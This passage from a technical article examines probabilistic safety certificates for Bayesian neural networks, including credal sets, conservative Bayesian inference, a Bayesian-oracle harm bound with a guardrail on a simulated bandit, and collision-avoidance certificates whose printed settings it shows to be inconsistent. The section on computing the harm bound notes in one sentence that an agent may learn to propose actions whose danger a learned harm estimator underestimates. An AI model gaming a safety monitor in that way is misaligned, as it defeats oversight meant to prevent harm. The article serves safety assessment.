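| Ten ordinary networks, averaged | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal set from ten ordinary networks | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The credal set did better than a single Bayesian network in every column. But it also used ten training runs instead of one, and the benchmark doesn't include ten Bayesian networks that share a prior. Much of the gain probably comes from having several networks, since the ten ordinary networks in the last row did at least as well with no variation in prior.

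Other comparisons by overlapping groups of researchers had results in the same direction. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), the credal Bayesian network scored 0.907 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, while a credal set from an ordinary ensemble scored 0.957.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tested whether credal sets contain the distribution of labels that about 50 people gave each CIFAR-10 test image. Its method, which perturbs the scores of a single trained network, gave a better combination of coverage and narrowness than the credal Bayesian network.

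The most worrying results come from medical images. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten priors for networks that classify blood cells under a microscope. On breast ultrasound images, these networks scored 0.001, and on retinal scans the score rounded to zero, so practically every foreign image ranked as more familiar than the blood cells. The ten posteriors apparently agreed on images none of them had been trained to recognise, and when they agree, a lower probability offers hardly any more protection than an ordinary one. Credal sets from ordinary ensembles also failed on these images, with scores of 0.025 and 0.180.

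Löhr and colleagues also corrupted the blood-cell images with increasing severity. Accuracy fell significantly, but the sets from the existing credal methods barely grew. They attribute this to the methods measuring disagreement between models trained on the same data, which makes the width of the set depend more on the training procedure than on the test image. Their alternative compares each test image with nearby training images and widens the set when there are few. It scored at least 0.9 on all six foreign medical data sets.

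### Whether ten widths represent the doubt

These studies measure predictive uncertainty, not certified bounds, but their choice of priors matters for certificates too. All ten priors are independent Gaussians with one standard deviation for the whole network. Only that standard deviation differs between them, over a 30-fold range, so the set excludes heavy tails, correlations and different widths for different layers. The benchmark also varied only the priors, although the method allows several likelihoods.

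The ten priors don't even cover Gaussians with standard deviations between theirs. The CIFAR-10 network has about 11 million weights, so a draw from the prior with standard deviation 0.1 has a length of about 330, and a draw from the prior with standard deviation 0.15 has a length of about 500. Each length varies by only about 0.1 from draw to draw. A Gaussian with standard deviation 0.12 puts nearly all its probability between those lengths, where a mixture of the two priors puts practically none. It therefore lies outside the credal set, and the lower probability is not guaranteed to hold for it.

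Checking only the narrowest and widest priors may not be enough to cover the range between them, because there is no general reason to expect $P_{\text{safe}}$ to change in only one direction as the prior widens. In the MNIST experiments of Blaas and Roberts, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as the prior variance increased.

Wide priors also loosen the box algorithm's bounds, as with the dead pixels. The lowest of ten bounds may therefore come from the prior with the loosest calculation rather than the prior under which the network is least safe. Certifying lists of samples would avoid this looseness. Adding more priors would fill some of the gaps, but each needs its own training run. The ten-prior method already took more than twenty times as long to train as the single-network method of Löhr and colleagues.

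### The least favourable prior

Researchers in software reliability, including Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, took a different approach called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the few things about the prior that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those statements could give.

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and specifies nothing else about the prior. The least favourable prior puts 99 per cent of its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 1 per cent on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \approx 0.0101$. Almost all of this comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, so lowering the claimed failure rate would barely reduce it.

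Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Let $x$ be the unknown rate of fatal accidents per mile. The assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that $x$ is at most an ambitious target $\epsilon$, and wants to show that $x$ is at most a less demanding limit $p$. The cars then drive $n$ miles without a fatal accident, and the probability of this is about $e^{-nx}$.

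To make the conclusion as weak as possible, the least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ at $\epsilon$, because a clean record is least likely there among the rates that meet the target. It puts the rest just above $p$, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable rates. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\mathrm{Prob}(x \le p \mid n \text{ clean miles}) \ \ge\ \frac{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\epsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-np}}.$$

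Here $p$ is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States that Kalra and Paddock (2016) used in *Driving to Safety*, and $\epsilon$ is $p/100$. The table shows how many fatality-free miles the cars need for 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Prior confidence in the target, $\theta$ | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
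| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |

A standard statistical test without a prior needs 275 million miles. Strong prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the driving required, but the result depends heavily on $\theta$. If the assessor claims $\theta = 0.9$ when the evidence justifies only 0.5, the guaranteed confidence after 69 million miles is 68 per cent, not 95. Because $\theta$ is a single number, other people can challenge it more easily than a Gaussian prior over a million weights.

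A single fatal accident reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. This happens because the assessor's statement allows a prior that puts all of $\theta$ on cars that never crash, and the accident rules those cars out. To avoid this, the assessor must also state, for instance, that the accident rate can't be below some small positive value.

This method works because the unknown is a single failure rate. An assessor could apply it to a neural network's failure rate in operation, but the result would be an average over inputs, like a PAC-Bayes certificate. Deriving $\theta$ from a high $P_{\text{safe}}$ would bring back the dependence on the network's prior.

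### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that a proposed action causes harm. It starts from a countable list of theories about the world, each of which predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for every action. The true theory $\tau^*$ must be on the list with a prior probability $P(\tau^*)$ above zero. The prior may otherwise be badly wrong, although a small $P(\tau^*)$ weakens the result.

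The proof uses the fact that the expected value of $1/P(\tau^* \mid \text{data})$ never increases when the data come from the true theory $\tau^*$. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$.

To use this, rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. That combined probability is at most 1, so if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the kept set $I^\alpha$ always contains the true theory with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, for every action $x$ at every time,

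$$\mathrm{Prob}(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, \text{data}) \ \le\ \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} \mathrm{Prob}(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, \text{data}).$$

Suppose there are five theories with equal prior probability, and the data have led to these values for one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.9 |
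| E | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The posterior average is 0.07. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 0.3, but the guarantee holds with only about 75 per cent probability. For the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01. The rule then keeps all five theories, and the bound rises to 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They select the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. After enough data, the harm probability under that theory is an upper bound on the true harm probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a designer can't tell when the guarantee begins.

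### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten binary features. An action's expected reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden binary vector, which has 1,024 possible values. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of explosion is above a chosen limit.

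Over 10,000 games, the guardrail blocked few actions when $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0, which kept the agent safe but meant it earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem gives a guarantee only for the smallest, most cautious values of $\alpha$ in this range. Each vector has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. At larger values of $\alpha$, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, which are the ones a guardrail most needs to block, large values usually gave an estimate that was too low.

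The experiment also gave the agent an ideal prior, the same uniform distribution from which the game drew the hidden vector. The results therefore show how conservative the bound is, but not how well it works with a bad prior.

### Applying the harm bound to neural networks

A Gaussian prior over continuous weights gives every weight vector a probability of zero, so the condition $P(\tau^*) > 0$ fails. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the number of networks finite. With 16 bits for each of the toy image classifier's 79,510 weights, a uniform prior gives each network a probability of about $10^{-383{,}000}$. The threshold $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller, so the kept set would include networks that fit the data very poorly, and some of them would predict harm for almost any action. Counting reordered copies as one network would raise each network's probability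 by a factor of only $10^{158}$.

A prior that favours short descriptions does better. The kind of prior that Lamb and colleagues used for their PAC-Bayes certificates gives an 80-bit description a probability of roughly $10^{-24}$. This is still far below 1/1,024, the probability at which the guardrail already blocked nearly everything in the bandit game.

The true theory may also be missing from the list, since no network of a given size describes the world exactly. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. The bound would cover the harm those theories predict, which could be lower than the true harm if the theories are wrong about rare events.

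Some theories fit the data equally well however much of it arrives. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays where the prior set it. A posterior average would always weight the two theories by that arbitrary ratio. With a small enough $\alpha$, the kept set is likely to contain both theories, so the bound can still flag an action that disables the sensor.

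Computing the bound is another open problem. A system would have to compute the posterior and then, before every action, search the kept set for the theory that rates that action most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do this quickly, but they acknowledge that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The proof also requires the exact posterior. If a variational approximation misses the region that contains the true theory, the search will never find it. If a learned network estimates the harm, the agent may learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

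## Use in high-stakes deployment decisions

The aircraft collision-avoidance study by Wicker and colleagues comes closest in this literature to a certificate prepared for a deployment decision. The system consists of 40 Bayesian networks, each trained on its own part of the encounter data. For each encounter, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The researchers divided all possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and computed a lower and an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each region. They called a region safe if the lower bound was above 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05.

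| Correct advisory | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak left | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Weak right | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Strong left | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| All regions | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |

The bottom row totals slightly more than 100 per cent because the printed counts do not sum exactly. Wicker and colleagues write that such a report "can be used by regulators and practitioners" to decide whether the system is safe to deploy.

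The system's accuracy was 92 per cent, so the table implies that about 18 per cent of its decisions were correct but not certifiably robust. A test score alone would not show this, or that strong turns had the worst results. The researchers suspect this is because the data set has fewer examples of strong turns. A developer could respond by collecting more.

However, "unsafe" covers failures of very different severity. The regions are as wide as the spacing between labelled encounters, so where the correct advisory changes between neighbouring regions, both count as safe only if the network switches exactly on their border. Some unsafe regions may contain only a slightly misplaced switch from a weak turn to a strong one. In others, the system might report no conflict when a collision is imminent.

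### Checking the settings

The study used five weight boxes per bound, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sampled weight vector. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights, including biases. Even a box centred on the posterior mean would hold only $0.98758^{1255}$ of the posterior, or about 1.5 parts in 10 million, so five boxes together hold less than one part in a million.

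With these settings, no lower bound can exceed 0.000001 and no upper bound can fall below 0.999999, so all 1.8 million regions should have been undecided. With about 5,000 parameters, the figure given in the paper's introduction for networks of this kind, the captured probability would be even smaller, below $10^{-26}$. The algorithms in the appendix use the same product formula, so they do not explain the difference.

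One possible explanation for the 2023 table is an error that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 paper's code, which counted combinations of weights that nobody had checked. Nobody has shown that the table came from that code. Even if it did, the faulty formula would give only about 0.09 for five safe boxes of this width. Either the boxes were wider or more numerous than the paper states, or the calculation went wrong in some other way.

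Two industrial examples in the same paper also fail the check. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, Wicker and colleagues required at least 70 per cent of the posterior to be safe, and they report certifying this for typical input changes of about 0.03. They used ten boxes of 2 standard deviations, which hold less than $10^{-19}$ of the posterior because the network has about 1,000 weights.

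A valid table may still be achievable. To hold 98 per cent of the posterior for 1,255 weights, a single box centred on the mean would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations on each side, which is not an absurd width for such a small network. When the same method was tested on the collision-avoidance task in 2024, a single box of suitable width gave an average lower bound of about 0.8 for a network trained with the robust likelihood. Recomputing the table might show that it is broadly right, but a regulator could not rely on it as printed.

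Certifiers need to check the verification software as well as the network, because a soundness proof on paper doesn't cover coding errors or floating-point rounding. Batten and colleagues suspected an error in part of the 2020 code, so they asked two experts to read that part without hinting at an error, and both found the same one. Other researchers found three exploitable flaws in a certification tool for ordinary networks. Two were programming bugs, and the third came from floating-point rounding.

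### From certified regions to a failure rate

Even if a recomputation confirmed the table's percentages, a certifier would still need to know how often the system will fail in use, which depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs. The 74 per cent figure weights every region equally, regardless of how often aircraft enter it.

Let $f$ be the fraction of real encounters that fall in certified-safe regions, and suppose that each encounter needs one decision from a freshly drawn network. The certificate then guarantees only that

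$$\text{failure probability} \ \le\ 0.02f + (1-f).$$

If encounters were spread evenly over the regions, this limit on the failure rate would be about 27 per cent. If 99.9 per cent of encounters fell in safe regions, it would be 2.1 per cent. The true rate could be far lower in both cases, but a threshold of 0.98 cannot guarantee a rate below 2 per cent.

Acceptable failure rates in aviation are much lower. Under European and American guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition is acceptable only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that once in every 100,000 flight hours, pilots and air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart and only the avoidance system could prevent a collision. A 2 per cent failure probability for that system would then allow one collision in 5 million flight hours, which is 200 times the limit.

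This comparison is only illustrative. Aviation engineers do not normally assign a failure probability to software errors. They control these errors through a development process that gets stricter as the possible consequences get worse. The 0.98 is also a probability over networks, not flights, so an engineer can't insert it directly into a calculation of failures per hour.

An encounter also takes an aircraft through many regions, and the guarantees for single regions weaken when combined. If the system keeps one network throughout an encounter that crosses 30 regions, each with a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.98, the guaranteed probability that this network is safe in all of them is $1 - 30 \times 0.02 = 0.40$. With 50 regions it falls to zero, because a different 2 per cent of the posterior could be unsafe in each one.

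A developer who plans to draw one network and keep it would do better to draw it first and verify it with a tool for ordinary networks. This would give a yes or no for each region, with no probability over weights. A posterior certificate makes more sense if the system keeps drawing new networks. For a system that averages the networks' predictions, Wicker and colleagues also computed bounds on the average, but they used larger regions with gaps between them, so their analysis does not cover every encounter.

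These certificates prove only that the network's outputs match the data set's labels. Proving that following those labels keeps aircraft apart is a separate task, which requires a model of how both aircraft move after each advisory.

### Asking about the prior and the inference

A sound bound for a deployed network holds under any prior. A certifier should still ask how the developer chose the prior, because it strongly influences how the network behaves in encounters that the training data barely cover. Wicker and colleagues used prior variances from 0.25 to 2.5 across their experiments. They do not explain these choices or show how the aircraft table would change under a different variance.

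Evidence on inference error matters when a developer claims that the system can detect when its predictions are uncertain. For example, the system might hand control to a pilot whenever the networks' predictions disagree. This fallback works only if the predictions disagree in unfamiliar encounters, and mean-field approximations can remove that disagreement.

### Chest X-rays and traffic signs

The 2024 tests also covered two tasks closer to commercial products. One was deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The images came in several resolutions, from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels, and the classifier was a small convolutional network trained with the robust likelihood. The aim was to certify the averaged decision.

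The certified lower bounds fell as the resolution rose. They were still informative at 128 by 128 pixels, but at 224 by 224 the method could certify nothing useful, probably because bound propagation is loose and has to allow for the worst combination of changes to all 50,176 pixels. A failed proof at this resolution does not show that the network is fragile. A hospital could not solve the problem by shrinking its images, since a coarser image may no longer show the signs of disease.

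The tests treated all mistakes as equally bad, which is unrealistic in medicine. If missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag every image with an averaged pneumonia probability above 1/11 (about 0.09). To certify a healthy verdict, the tool would then have to prove that this probability stays below 0.09, rather than 0.5, throughout the region. Wicker and colleagues describe how to extend their bounds to unequal losses, but the published X-ray results don't include an example of this.

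The researchers also tested whether the X-ray network would stay uncertain about images that are not X-rays. They counted it as uncertain if neither class could reach a probability of 0.8 anywhere in the region around an image. For very small pixel changes, they could certify uncertainty much more often for handwritten digits than for clothing images. At 224 by 224 pixels, they could not certify it for either.

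This is a weak test of medical safety. With a threshold of 0.8, the network can give a picture of a shoe a 79 per cent probability of pneumonia and still count as uncertain. The unfamiliar images a hospital will encounter are X-rays from a different scanner or of a disease missing from the training data. These resemble the training images much more than clothing does, and clothing was already harder than digits. The credal networks that ranked foreign medical images as more familiar than blood cells are a further reason for concern.

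Results for traffic signs show a trade-off between accuracy and certification. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of sign apart. Ordinary training gave 98 per cent accuracy, but they could not certify any images. With the robust likelihood, they reported certifying 53.8 per cent of 250 images for colour changes of up to 2/255, but accuracy fell to 72 per cent. They concede that this is not good enough for deployment. The certified share is doubtful for the same reason as the certificate of 0.81, which came from the same network. That doubt does not apply to the loss of accuracy, which does not depend on weight boxes.

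The 2024 network distinguished three kinds of sign with 96 per cent accuracy, but its certificates covered colour changes of only up to 0.001. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the ordinary 256-step scale is about 0.004, so the certified region around a digital photograph contains no other digital photograph. The certificate could still cover small numerical differences inside the software, but not a change that a camera or an attacker could make to the stored image.

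Random noise was the easiest unfamiliar input to certify as uncertain in the 2023 study. Using a threshold of 0.55, Wicker and colleagues reported certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 noise images, 8 of 10 nonsense signs and 9 of 10 foreign signs. The samples of signs are tiny, and the network had learned the task poorly, so its low confidence may reflect poor learning more than an ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The 2024 tests similarly found that posteriors could be provably uncertain about noise without being provably uncertain about more structured images. This difference matters for deployment because a car is more likely to encounter foreign signs than random noise.

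### The gap in size

The collision-avoidance networks have about 1,255 weights each, and the 2023 traffic-sign network has 471,000. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million, and some downloadable language models have more than a trillion. In Batten and colleagues' corrected experiments, the certified bound had already fallen to zero at 1.9 million weights, with pixel changes of only 0.001.

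The box needed to capture a given share of the posterior widens slowly as the number of weights grows. To hold half the posterior, a box centred on the mean must extend about 3.5 standard deviations in each direction for 1,255 weights and about 7.2 for a trillion. The greater difficulty is that interval propagation gives loose bounds, which get looser in larger layers. For the neuron with 100 inputs and a box of 4 standard deviations, the interval allowed shifts of up to 40 times the output's standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs and a box of 7.2 standard deviations, the factor is 720, and the looseness compounds over dozens of layers.

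Batten and colleagues suggest replacing bound propagation with tighter verification methods. Sampling whole networks avoids weight boxes, but a tool then has to verify each sampled network, which nobody can do for a model with a trillion weights.

Language models also have no obvious specification to verify. For an image classifier, a box of pixel values reasonably approximates "images that look the same", and "the stop-sign score is highest" is a simple inequality. Nobody has a comparable formula for all the ways to phrase a dangerous request or for the set of harmless replies. The methods described here are therefore candidates for small controllers and classifiers with numerical inputs, and for small components inside larger systems.

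### What current rules and standards require

The main European rules and international standards for learned components do not set requirements for Bayesian priors. A certificate could help meet several of the requirements they do set, but not others.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, applicants should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent them. They should also provide quantified bounds on how well the model generalises and verify that the trained model is stable and robust. A posterior certificate would be relevant to robustness, and a PAC-Bayes certificate to generalisation. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

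In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in safety-related systems in road vehicles. Manufacturers build an assurance argument, in which they explain why the system is safe enough and link each claim to evidence about requirements, data, testing and operation. The specification also covers confidence in the software tools used to develop a model. Verification tools should get similar scrutiny because they can contain mistakes like the one in the 2020 code.

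Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must declare the accuracy level and how they measured it and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold or require a proof. The Act separately requires technical documentation of key design choices and the assumptions behind them. The prior of a Bayesian network fits that description, so a regulator could reasonably ask about it under the existing text.

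These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As passed in 2024, the Act covers many medical devices directly but leaves aircraft and cars to their own sector laws, which must take its requirements into account.

### Evidence or false precision

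Supporters of certificates can point out that a sound bound covers every input in a region, which no finite set of tests does. Such a bound errs only on the cautious side for the distribution it certifies. Safety engineers rarely rely on a single kind of evidence, so a certificate can be useful without answering every question. It can be used alongside test results, simulations and operating records in an assurance argument, and it can show where these need more work, as the weak results for strong turns did.

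Certificates of failure may be the most useful kind. Each comes with an input on which every network in a box of weights fails, so an engineer can run some of those networks and see the failure. That failure is a reason to fix the system even if the prior is poor or the box's probability was miscalculated.

The opposing argument is that readers who were not involved in the calculation will mistake a number such as 0.98 for a measured reliability. In the linear example, an over-tight prior alone gave an unsafe system a 0.99999 probability of being safe. The published aircraft table has the additional problem that its stated settings could not have produced it. Yet it gives percentages to one decimal place, and a reader would have to multiply out the box probabilities to notice anything wrong.

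An approval target can also distort the design. If approval depended on the share of certified regions, a developer could raise that share by cooling the posterior or choosing a prior that narrows it, without necessarily improving the decisions. The developer could also adjust the thresholds, which Wicker and colleagues leave to practitioners. They chose 0.98 for the aircraft task and 0.7 for the industrial tasks.

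The objection is strongest when someone multiplies a certified probability into a risk calculation, because the result then depends on every assumption in the posterior. It is much weaker when the claim is that the averaged decision of a stored list of networks cannot change within a stated region. That claim contains no probability to misread, and another team can check it with the weights and a different tool. Conservative Bayesian inference is a more transparent way to reason about failure rates.

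### What a submission should disclose

A certifier cannot reconstruct the choices behind a posterior from the final bound. A developer who submits a certificate should therefore provide at least the following:

- **The system and the claim.** State whether the software keeps one network, draws a new one for each decision or averages several, and give the bound that matches. Describe each input region in physical units, with an estimate of how often real inputs will fall in it.
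- **The prior.** Give its family and its variance for every layer, explain the choice, and say whether anyone adjusted it after seeing certified results.
- **The likelihood and temperature.** Include any data augmentation or robust likelihood, and say whether the temperature sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. If it is not 1, explain what error it is meant to correct.
- **The inference method.** Report how closely it matches a more accurate method under the same prior, on a smaller version of the task if necessary, and include inputs unlike the training data.
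- **The verification settings.** Give the number and width of the weight boxes, the total posterior probability they hold, and the exact version of the code. The total probability would have exposed the problem with the aircraft table at once.
- **The certificate under alternatives.** Repeat the training and certification with wider and narrower priors, at a temperature of 1, and with a second inference method. Report every result beside clean accuracy, along with a certificate for the untrained prior.

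The last item is practical for a small system. Wicker and colleagues computed all the bounds for the aircraft table in 61 hours on four graphics cards and four processors. At that rate, five alternatives would take about 13 days, plus the time to train 200 more small networks. Wider boxes would add little computing time, but a more thorough search with many more boxes would add a lot.

The developer should show how the results change for each region, because the total can stay the same even when many regions change. If a wider prior made 100,000 regions lose their certificates and another 100,000 gain them, the share certified safe would still be 74 per cent. A certifier would want to know whether the regions that changed cover rare encounters at long range or aircraft about to collide.
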